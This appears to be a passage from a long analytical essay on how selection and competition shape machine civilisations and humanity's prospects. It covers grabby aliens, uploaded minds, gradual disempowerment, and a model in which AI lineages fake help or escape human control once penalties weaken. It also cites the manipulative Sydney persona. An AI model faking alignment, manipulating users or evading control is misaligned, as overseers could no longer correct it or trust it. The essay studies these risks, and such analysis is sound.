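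The third is the speed of expansion, which they estimate from the fact that we see no such civilisations. Suppose a civilisation starts a billion light years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, we then have another billion years to see it coming. At 90 per cent we have 111 million years, and at 99 per cent only 10 million. If civilisations expanded slowly, one would probably fill part of our sky by now, so they infer a speed above about three quarters of light speed.

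The model's main estimates are:

- Grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume.
- Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- We could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

At Armstrong and Sandberg's density of roughly 400,000 galaxies per cubic billion light years, these territories would be about 0.6 to 4 billion light years across. The nearest such civilisation would then probably have started far outside our galaxy.

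The model's weakest point is that it relies heavily on one case. The date of our appearance is a single observation, and the number of hard steps is estimated from the history of one planet. Our early appearance is also less puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable, for example because of stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life needs conditions like Earth's, whereas it might also arise on ocean worlds, which would suffer less from such problems.

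*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion would be visible. If machines spread without rebuilding stars or galaxies, the lack of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence that none exists. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes could be subtle, in which case expansion could be slower and astronomers should look for long circular arcs where one territory meets another.

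### What searches have covered

Freitas looked for objects at the Lagrange points, places near the Earth and Moon where a probe could stay with little effort, and found none. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, and found no signs of a probe. The bright spots on Ceres, which Kowald considered prime candidates, are most likely ice and salt.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes searches for alien artefacts as underdeveloped. Even the asteroids that spacecraft have visited could hold a small or buried machine. AI models have already identified debris from human missions in lunar images, and Centauri Dreams (2026) suggests they might also find an alien object there.

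Large structures are easier to rule out. Hanson cites a 1997 result that no civilisation around nearby stars intercepts as much as 1 per cent of its star's light. According to the 2026 paper, civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but quiet machines remain possible. Freitas had reached a similar view by 1983. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he wrote that the observations could exclude only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology".

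Those are the machines the argument about selfishness predicts, so the silence is better evidence against them than against modest or careful ones. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would probably not have evolved if such machines had reached Earth early on. Anyone who wonders about aliens must live somewhere that replicators have not yet consumed, however common replicators are elsewhere.

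### Rare beginnings or rare expansion

The lack of visible machine civilisations mainly puts an upper limit on how often visible expansion begins near us. If expansions begin independently and we should expect three to have begun in our galaxy by now, the chance of seeing none is about 5 per cent. The expected number is therefore probably below three, unless the machines are hard to see.

That number depends on both how often technology arises and how often it leads to expansion, and we can't tell the two apart from silence alone. Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets. If one in a billion produces a technological species and every such species expands, the expected number is one. It is also one if one planet in a thousand produces such a species and only one species in a million expands. The sky would look the same in both cases, but humans would almost certainly expand in the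 first and almost certainly not in the second.

Finding quiet aliens would help tell these cases apart. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations can turn grabby for even one other quiet one to have existed in our galaxy. A radio signal from a neighbour could therefore lower our estimate of our chances of expanding, while continued silence would not settle the question.

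We can learn even less from the silence about the values our machines would have. Shulman's Eudaimonians, who race first and build happy societies later, would look much like Locusts from a distance until the race ended. If neither has started near us, we have no example from which to learn which is more common or which our own civilisation would resemble.

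## What competition could do to machine minds

A galaxy full of contented machines could look the same through a telescope as one full of machines that feel nothing. Bostrom and Hanson both try to work out which one competition would produce, starting with the economics of minds that anyone can copy.

### Copying and wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The copy would have her skills but none of her possessions, and would live on a lawyer's wage. If she doesn't mind having a double, she will probably agree as long as the copy would find life worth living on that wage. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept.

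Suppose there are 10,000 contract lawyers who each earn $100,000 a year, and the wage halves whenever their number quadruples. Running an upload costs $1,000 a year for hardware and electricity.

| Lawyers | Wage of each | Left after running costs | Wages of all lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 | $1 billion |
| 160,000 | $25,000 | $24,000 | $4 billion |
| 4 million | $5,000 | $4,000 | $20 billion |
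| 25 million | $2,000 | $1,000 | $50 billion |
| 100 million | $1,000 | nothing | $100 billion |

Each new copy earns enough to cover its cost until there are 100 million lawyers, which takes a little over 13 months if their number doubles every month. The profession as a whole then earns a hundred times as much as before, but each lawyer earns a hundredth as much and spends all of it on running costs. Cheaper hardware wouldn't make them richer, because if the running cost fell to $500, their number would quadruple and the wage would fall to $500 too.

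Most lawyers would refuse to work for so little, but even if only one of the original 10,000 agrees, her copies can fill the whole market.

The argument assumes that some uploads are willing to copy themselves and that nobody organises to keep wages up. Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson making both assumptions. A law that limited copying would also stop wages from falling. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise wages by making human workers more productive, and lower them only once they can take over most jobs. But a copy of a whole worker can take over that worker's job from the start.

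### Hanson's age of em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society in which this has happened. "Em", short for emulation, is Hanson's word for an upload. He expects copies of about 1,000 very productive people to earn most wages, and almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting services. Ems work perhaps 12 hours a day. Most are short-lived copies that do one task and then end or retire.

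Hanson nevertheless thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. A poor em has little to spend beyond its running costs, but it doesn't suffer hunger, illness or pain. Ems spend their free time in spectacular virtual worlds. Employers choose people who love their jobs, and the copies remember agreeing to the work. Like Shulman's uploads, they don't regard the end of a short-lived copy as a death. His summary in the first chapter of *The Age of Em* ends, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." In 1994 he had likened uploads who would rather have many poor copies than one rich one to parents, who accept the expense of children.

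It is unclear how poor ems would be. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) raises the question of whether wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. An em would have a third of its income left for whatever it enjoys at 50 per cent, but almost nothing at 1 per cent.

Hanson also relies on the fact that most ems would remember plenty of recent leisure. But suppose an em takes a day off and then makes 1,000 copies, each of which works for an hour and ends. All 1,000 remember the day off, although only one em lived through it. Together they have experienced 24 hours of leisure and 1,000 hours of work.

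Ems' own testimony would also be hard to interpret. Hanson expects low wages to select people who value life even when it is hard or short. Someone can badly want to go on living without enjoying it, and it is the wanting that helps a lineage survive. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports surveys in which people living in poverty reject the romantic view of life on very little. These surveys are only a rough guide to ems, who would be neither hungry nor ill.

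The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why employers wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He thought this made it "silly" to discuss ems' love lives. If Caplan is right, Hanson's em population could be much less human than the population it was copied from, even if nobody altered the copied brains.

### Why people have time for leisure

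Bostrom calls the present an evolutionary disequilibrium because people's inherited preferences don't maximise their number of descendants under modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and very few men do. Hanson calls our age a "dreamtime" and considers the low fertility of rich countries its most dramatic sign.

If technology and society stopped changing, selection would favour people who wanted more children or disliked birth control. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious group whose women had nine children on average in the mid-twentieth century. If such a group started as one in 10,000 people and kept up that birth rate while everyone else only replaced themselves, it would outnumber the rest in a little over six generations. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, because upbringing is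 an unreliable way to pass on values. Copying an upload preserves its values far more reliably, so Hanson expects values to evolve quickly among uploads.

Economic growth can't keep incomes ahead of population forever. Even at 1 per cent a year, a million years of growth would multiply the economy by about 10⁴³⁰⁰, and Hanson doubts that physics allows anything close to that. Unless someone limits reproduction, he expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence, as nearly all animals do and most humans did before 1800.

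But disequilibrium doesn't explain all leisure. Bostrom points out that people already did many apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Play and art presumably helped people reproduce then, or at least didn't hinder them enough to disappear. Whether they survive among machines depends on whether they bring any advantage under the new conditions.

### Minds that outsource themselves

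Bostrom's first scenario begins when engineers can separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that seldom does arithmetic stops maintaining its own arithmetic module and rents one when needed. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Finally it pays an executive module to examine its goals and make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and at subsistence wages they can't afford to continue for long. In the end there may be single modules and vast colonies of modules, none of which resembles a person.

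Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares this with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a dish with the materials it needed for copying, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The fastest-copying strands took over, and after 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. They could lose so much because Spiegelman supplied the enzyme that copied them, just as Tierra's parasites could do without a copying routine because their neighbours had one. Both cases show that replicators tend to lose abilities that others provide. They are a weaker guide to minds that have to work to support themselves, since neither the RNA nor Ray's programs had to do anything except copy themselves.

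Outsourcing might also stop early. If a language module works well only with the mathematics module it developed alongside, the most efficient unit could be a bundle about as large as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it. Evolution had to build our minds from neurons, with no way to copy a single ability or send large amounts of data between brains. Machine minds would not have those limits, so a different arrangement might be best for them.

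Hanson assumes in his book that brains remain too complicated to take apart, so he expects ems to keep the major human capacities, though with weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. Bostrom's scenario begins when that assumption fails. Hanson said in 1994 that many of his forecasts might no longer apply once engineers could split minds into parts, so Bostrom's future could follow Hanson's.

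### Whether selection would keep consciousness

Selection acts on what a mind does and what it costs. As Hanson noted in 1994, an upload must act as if it has feelings, because it acts like the original brain. If an unconscious design did the same work for 1 per cent less, customers would have no reason to prefer the conscious one, and the cheaper design would spread.

There may be no such design. Some philosophers think consciousness is a certain kind of information processing, in which case no machine could do that processing without being conscious. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialised processes at once. An executive module that kept all the others informed might then be conscious, or be part of something that is. Modules that only answered narrow requests, as a calculator does, would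 probably not be conscious.

If consciousness is instead a side effect of doing the work with neurons, or one of several ways to do it, we can infer little from its evolution in animals about whether machines would keep it. Nobody knows which view is right. Bostrom claims only that we shouldn't count on consciousness surviving, and this uncertainty is enough to support that claim.

### Work without play

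In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life good, including humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. The fittest way to live might be constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Some leisure increases total output, because tired workers make mistakes. Hanson expects selection to remove only "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute enough to long-term productivity. An hour of music would survive if it added more than an hour's output. But if employers can start a rested copy for every task, as Shulman proposed, only the upload that serves as the template needs to rest.

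Art might also survive as a way to show off. A sick peacock can't grow a magnificent tail, so the tail is a sign of health that is hard to fake, and wit or dancing may do the same for people. Biologists call this costly signalling. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on it:

- Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without them.
- Inspectors could check an ability directly. Banks already pay more attention to an applicant's accounts than to his watch.
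- A display can be worthless in itself. In potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by having great quantities of wealth destroyed.

An upload that let an employer inspect its mind would expose its secrets, and a thief who stole a copy could enslave it. Hanson suggests a "safe", a sealed computer in which a copy of the employer could thoroughly examine a copy of the applicant and send out only a single yes or no. If safes worked, uploads would no longer need displays to prove their skill. Hanson expects them to show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and know each other better, though they would still advertise their loyalty to their teams. Displays would probably last longest between rivals who would never agree to an inspection, and those displays are at least as likely to be shows of force as songs.

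### Holding a share

Agents who value more than reproduction wouldn't have to live on wages if they owned capital. Suppose they own half the world's capital and purely competitive agents own the other half. Capital earns 5 per cent a year. The competitive agents reinvest all of it, while the others reinvest four percentage points and spend one on the things they love. After 100 years, the agents who spend are about 50 times richer, but their share of the world's capital has fallen from 50 to 28 per cent. After 500 years, their share is 0.8 per cent.

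Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat from one in which the losers run out of resources and die. He calls both disasters because in either case most resources go to purposes he thinks have little value. People who care mainly about how well existing individuals live will find the slow decline less alarming, at least until the economy stops growing and the losers' shrinking share leaves them with fewer resources.

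Bostrom has three further doubts about relying on ownership. Powerful rivals could steal the capital, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The owners' values could change, or their offspring could have different ones. And if a million agents all want good lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay for them. Hanson is less worried about theft, because the institutions that protect weak owners also keep the peace among strong ones. He expected uploads who refuse to multiply to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

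Bostrom doubts that the agents would divide neatly into two armies if property rights collapsed. Less efficient agents could bargain for a place in a mixed alliance. If its members could make permanent commitments, for instance by letting the others inspect and lock in their motives, the less efficient ones would still be safe after the alliance won.

A machine mind could also compete now and enjoy life later. In Shulman's version the race through space eventually ends, but ordinary economic competition has no set end, so an upload that suppresses its love of art to keep its job may have to suppress it forever. Carlsmith has the same worry about values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering. He thinks they could remain at a disadvantage even if engineers learned to give machines exactly the values they intended.

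### Whether such a world would be worth having

Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. He fears a society richer and cleverer than ours in which nobody is left to benefit, which he calls uninhabited. He compares its colonies of modules to companies and states, which are highly complex but which we usually value only for what they do for the people in them.

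Others think we are poor judges of our successors. A reader of Sotala's essay suggested that whatever we evolve into may be much better, by its own standards, than what we are now. Hanson argues that foragers would have found many farming customs wrong, and that farmers would have thought the same of ours. He accepts in Overcoming Bias' *Earth a Status Report* that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values. He asks readers of his book to try to see the em world as its residents would before disowning it.

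That is a fair request on behalf of strange but conscious beings, such as ems who prefer working long hours to having romantic relationships. It doesn't help with Bostrom's first scenario, since an uninhabited society has no conscious beings whose point of view we could take. But we could be wrong about which societies are uninhabited. A colony of modules might have experiences but no way to express them, and a program descended from human uploads might keep describing feelings that its lineage lost long ago.

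Even certainty about consciousness wouldn't settle which scenario is worse. Hanson mentions anti-natalists, who believe life's pains outweigh its pleasures. They would presumably choose the empty world over one full of conscious drudgery, and many other people might agree if the drudgery were miserable. We can't tell from the economics whether it would be, because competition would tend to eliminate misery that slows workers down but could spread misery that makes them work harder.

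### Torres and Ćirković on a colonised universe

Minds that kept both consciousness and love could still make each other's lives terrible. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that this would happen among space colonies. Colonists would evolve and redesign themselves into different species, with their own ideologies and perhaps no common language. Some might doubt that others were conscious, and so feel free to harm them. Even if no species were aggressive, one might mistake a neighbour's defences for preparations to attack and arm itself in response, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma.

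On Earth, a state can break the spiral by protecting everyone. Torres thinks space is too large for this to work. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach a planet 20.4 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to return. Deterrence might also fail, because a victim could find it hard to tell which of billions of species had attacked.

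In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that machine civilisations would leave them behind. This is the weakest part of his reply, because Lewontin's conditions apply to machines as well and the security dilemma requires only mistrust. Ćirković himself relies on selection when he predicts that a machine bent on making spaceships would spread its values further than one bent on making paperclips.

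His argument about war is stronger. Like Hanson, he expects defenders to have a large advantage, and he adds that an invader could usually find undefended stars instead. He also calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 suns would release. Torres's fear of galaxy-destroying weapons therefore seems misplaced, though smaller weapons could still ruin individual worlds.

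Ćirković objects on moral grounds that Torres's argument counts against diversity anywhere. He argues that minds on Earth will diverge too, and that preventing this would take a repressive government. He blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. But Torres's argument depends on distance. A government on Earth can reach a conflict in time to stop it, so it doesn't have to make everyone alike. Ćirković's objection is much stronger against a plan to keep the peace in space by forbidding colonists to diverge.

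## What would happen to humanity

The last claim in the argument is that selfish machines take the matter, energy and computing power that humans need. People might then be unable to afford necessities, or they might stay comfortable but lose their say in how the world is run. They might also survive as property owners, protected by laws that machines also need, go unnoticed by machines with other interests, or merge with machines.

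### Competition for land and energy

Machines could harm people just by outbidding them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems might drive up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, even while the economy grew.

Suppose a hectare of farmland grows eight tonnes of wheat a year, worth $2,000, and an AI company offers $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. Ignoring costs, farmers would keep growing wheat only if its price rose tenfold. Someone who eats 200 kilograms of grain a year would then pay $500 for it instead of $50. A rich person could easily afford this, but someone whose wages had collapsed might go hungry.

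One data centre needs only a few fields. Land prices keep rising only if demand for land does, which would happen if machines, like Hanson's uploaded lawyers, kept making copies that could earn enough to cover their own costs.

The usual economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People could still sell their work as long as machines had more valuable things to do. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their feed. People have better protection than horses because they own the land and can vote to keep it for food, though they might not keep that power.

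### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument requires neither a selfish machine nor a sudden seizure of power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people to function. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate.

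If AI does this work better, the competition Hendrycks describes between companies will push people out of it, and states that rely on human officials will fall behind their rivals. This is selection among institutions, and it can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

People might not feel poor at first. If the economy grows twentyfold while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 6 per cent, workers still earn twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to meet basic needs.

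Culture could drift in the same way. Ideas that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, which limited the harm an idea could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users and journalists published their conversations with Sydney, which became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company.

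One institution may not be able to correct another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Political scientists study "rentier states", which get their money from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their people. Saudis and Omanis have little say in government but are on average fairly well off, so *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that they would lose income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist beforehand. But oil states still need human soldiers and police,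 and a state run by AI might not.

People could begin to lose influence while most of them still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams do better but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values even though people still take part in it.

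*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes a similar process inside AI companies. Staff protect their AI, obtain computing power for it and improve it, as Omohundro expected an AI to do for itself. They are also handing more of this work to the AI. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review its work.

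The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, as if nobody would organise against the change. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

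This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt the outcome, because countries and companies that resisted could still lose to those that didn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. It is not permanent while they can still change the law or switch the systems off. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for avoiding disempowerment.

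### Laws that machines also need

Hanson is more hopeful, at least for people who own something. He argues that the rules protecting weak owners also keep the peace among strong ones, and this argument would cover humans as well as uploads. He compares humans in such a world to retired people, whose savings are safe although younger workers could easily overpower them.

Like the agents who spent part of their returns each year, human owners could grow richer even as their share of the economy shrank, as long as necessities stayed affordable.

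The comparison with retirement has a weakness, since workers expect to grow old but machines don't expect to become human. European settlers in North America set a worse precedent by enforcing property law among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples. The strong can keep rules among themselves and exclude the weak, especially when the two groups are easy to tell apart. Excluding humans would be harder if people and machines held shares in the same companies, because seizing the human shares would alarm the other investors.

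*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes bringing AI agents under the law through "A-corps", companies owned by humans but run by AI systems. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by giving AI control of much of the economy. It replies that AI's share of the economy will grow anyway, and that protection against some kinds of disempowerment must come from politics.

Politics would matter most to people with no property. If Hanson is right, machines would have a reason to respect ownership, but no reason to feed people who own nothing and can't earn enough to eat. Those people would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

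### Machines with other interests

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, expects the most capable machines to pay us little attention, because he thinks intelligent beings are mainly interested in others like themselves. He also points out that nearly all matter and energy is away from Earth, so ambitious machines would leave. In his view, we would be like ants, which people seldom go out of their way to exterminate.

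Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that used all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. In a race like the one Hanson describes, such a small loss would not matter for a very long time.

But people leave ants alone only until they want to build on the nest. A swarm of solar collectors like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe would darken the Earth unless its builders left a gap, and machines indifferent to humans would have no reason to leave one. The machines would also start on Earth and need its mines and power stations before they could leave.

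Selection makes it even less safe to rely on machines neglecting us. Machines that leave stop competing with us, but they also stop competing with any machines that stay. A few stragglers could then multiply until they filled the region, as in the interior of Hanson's expanding wave. Humans would be safe only if all the machines left or those that stayed had some reason to restrain themselves.

Estep gives a different reason for optimism. A single AI without rivals could protect itself with modest defences and might then have no reason to expand further. Estep thinks people who expect endless expansion are attributing to AI the habits of organisms, which evolved under constant competition. The argument is plausible for an AI that wants only to be safe, but it doesn't apply to one that could always use more resources to pursue its goal, such as Omohundro's chess robot, or to a world with many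 competing machines.

### When helping humans pays

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. In their November 2026 model, Lo and Zhao work out the conditions under which natural selection would produce this kindness.

The individuals in the model are "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power running AI. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited way of behaving. An aligned instance uses part of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances. Like "selfish", the terms "aligned" and "self-directed" describe only behaviour.

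For alignment to spread, an aligned lineage needs an advantage that its rivals don't share. Helping humans in general is not enough, because if people get richer as a result and run more AI, rival lineages that contributed nothing will benefit just as much.

Lo and Zhao find one in shared failures. Instances of the same lineage often rely on the same software and data centres, so a single fault can stop them all. People then have to restore them, and may prefer to restore those that have been helpful. The model uses these quantities:

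- *f* is the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.
- *c* is the share of its resources that an aligned instance gives up.
- *m* is the number of instances that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle of training and use, which lasts from three months to a year.
- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- *s* is the accuracy of human targeting, meaning the chance that people restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
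- *H* is the number of instances that human restoration adds for each instance restored, and *A* is the number that the lineage can recover per instance without help.

The lineage's long-run growth rate is

*p* ln[(1 − *s*)*H* + *A* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*H*] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

The first part covers cycles with a failure and the second covers normal ones. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so one very bad cycle can undo many good ones.

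In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a failure happens in 5 per cent of cycles, helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, and an instance that keeps all its resources doubles in a normal cycle. People target perfectly (*s* = 1) and *H* is 1. The lineage can't restore itself at all.

| Share of instances that help | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, failure | Typical growth factor per cycle |
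|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 | dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The lineage does best when half its instances help. After 100 cycles it is typically about five times as large as one in which every instance helps, and about 60 times as large as one in which a tenth do. Alignment works like insurance, which costs a little every year and pays out in a disaster. Selection can favour alignment even though no instance foresees the disaster.

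People could also reward aligned instances in normal times, for example with extra computing power. If targeting is 90 per cent accurate, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a normal cycle's output offsets the 10 per cent that aligned instances lose by helping, and selection then favours complete alignment. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness.

### How the advantage disappears

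Without such rewards, the share of aligned instances that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses in incentive because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is the effect of its ability to restore itself.

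In the example, lowering the accuracy of targeting from 100 to 90 per cent reduces the favoured share from 50 to 38 per cent. If the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, the share falls to 14 per cent. Below an accuracy of about 74 per cent, selection favours no alignment, even in machines that depend completely on people. Once a lineage can restore itself 53 per cent as well as people can, selection favours no alignment even if targeting is perfect.

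Machines could cross the second threshold by investing in their own backups and repairs. In the model, selection favours putting all resources into self-repair as soon as a unit spent there protects the lineage better than a unit spent on helping people.

They could also cross this threshold just by multiplying. Suppose people have enough capacity to restore a million instances fully, and each instance can restore itself a tenth as well as people can. With perfect targeting, alignment stops being advantageous once about 5.3 million instances share the same human help. Some kinds of help don't run out this way, since one software patch can repair any number of copies.

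Human behaviour could change as well. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the alignment that results. Targeting help this way is therefore a public good, like clean air, and people who leave it to others do slightly better. In the example, if some people always target correctly and the rest choose at random, at least 49 per cent must target before selection favours any alignment. In the model, targeting disappears if it brings no private benefit. With some private benefit it can spread, but only if enough people already do it.

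### Some help may be too little

Humanity could die out even if some AI instances remain aligned. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances raise human population growth, that self-directed instances lower it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more common relative to people. If one self-directed instance lowers growth as much as one aligned instance raises it, and nothing limits these effects, about half the instances must be aligned for the human population to keep growing. In the case where selection favours an aligned share of 14 per cent, some machines would go on helping people while the human population fell to zero.

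That result requires machines that can keep growing without human help. If they need people to restore them after every failure, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so the machines decline too and the human population can recover. Complete dependence therefore protects humans from extinction in the model, even when it does not produce enough alignment.

Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. When human help increases with the human population, people and machines are in a race. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures struck. Within ten human generations, alignment rose above the level humans needed in 52 per cent of them. Early failures helped because they held the machines back while the human population grew.

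Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which machines could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 per cent of them, or 36 per cent if people added a reward worth a fifth of normal output. The ranges were illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they show that the result depends heavily on rewards in normal times.

People can currently use a more direct method and stop self-directed systems from copying themselves. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, one judgement in ten is wrong, helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, faking help uses 15 per cent, and escaping human control uses 20 per cent. Genuine help spreads best only if the penalty removes between 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's copies. If the penalty is lighter, selfish systems spread faster. If it is heavier, mistaken punishment removes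 so many copies of honest systems that the fakers outgrow them.

Even successful control leaves the underlying incentives unchanged. Suppose control ends, people go on helping all systems alike, and full alignment reduces a lineage's replication by 5 per cent per machine generation. Over 50 machine generations, or about one human generation, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed rival would fall to roughly 8 per cent of its starting value. The decline can also be slow enough to mislead observers. In one simulation, the aligned share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation after control ended, but it was on course to fall to 20 per cent.

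The model has several weaknesses. In it, a shared failure destroys every instance that nobody restores, but Lo and Zhao have no record of such failures to estimate their frequency from. In most of the analysis, they also assume that machines adapt immediately and that instances of a lineage act independently. If all the copies act together, as in one of Shulman's superorganisms, the lineage can't be partly aligned. In the example with perfect targeting, alignment then disappears once self-repair reaches 16 per cent of human capacity, rather than 53 per cent.

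People are modelled even more crudely. Human targeting is represented as an inherited habit that changes over generations, whereas a real government could hire inspectors next year. Companies would probably do much of the restoring, and they would favour systems that make money, which may not be the ones that help people. The thresholds are therefore a guide to what matters, but the percentages mean little outside the examples.

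### Becoming one individual

Humans and AI might also become parts of a single unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, rather than remain separate competitors. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing dependence could bring this about. Biologists call this a transition in individuality. Earlier transitions turned single cells into bodies and merged two kinds of microbe into the complex cells of plants and animals.

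Selection can act on a human and an AI as a unit only if the pair produces something like offspring that resemble it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests a simple way to arrange this. Society would require everyone to carry an AI device and would give each child one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, so children would inherit AI as well as genes. If some combinations of the two led to more children than others, they would spread, and later generations of humans and devices might become unable to manage without each other.

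Rainey uses an experiment on bacteria to illustrate how powerful an outside rule can be. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green cells, which differed only in a fluorescent marker. Every two days they chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both colours survived, because selection between wells overcame competition within them, even though the red and green cells had no bond at the start.

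People would evolve much more slowly than machines. With the same 5 per cent advantage as the type B machines in the first example, a type of pair would need about 2,400 years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. Few devices would resemble a grandparent's after decades of updates. Rainey thinks such transitions could begin soon, but most of the change would come long afterwards.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a hypothetical business that stores its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Someone copies the system to a new place, where it recruits staff and builds a similar business. If companies reproduced this way, competition would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. Those companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI system's instructions.

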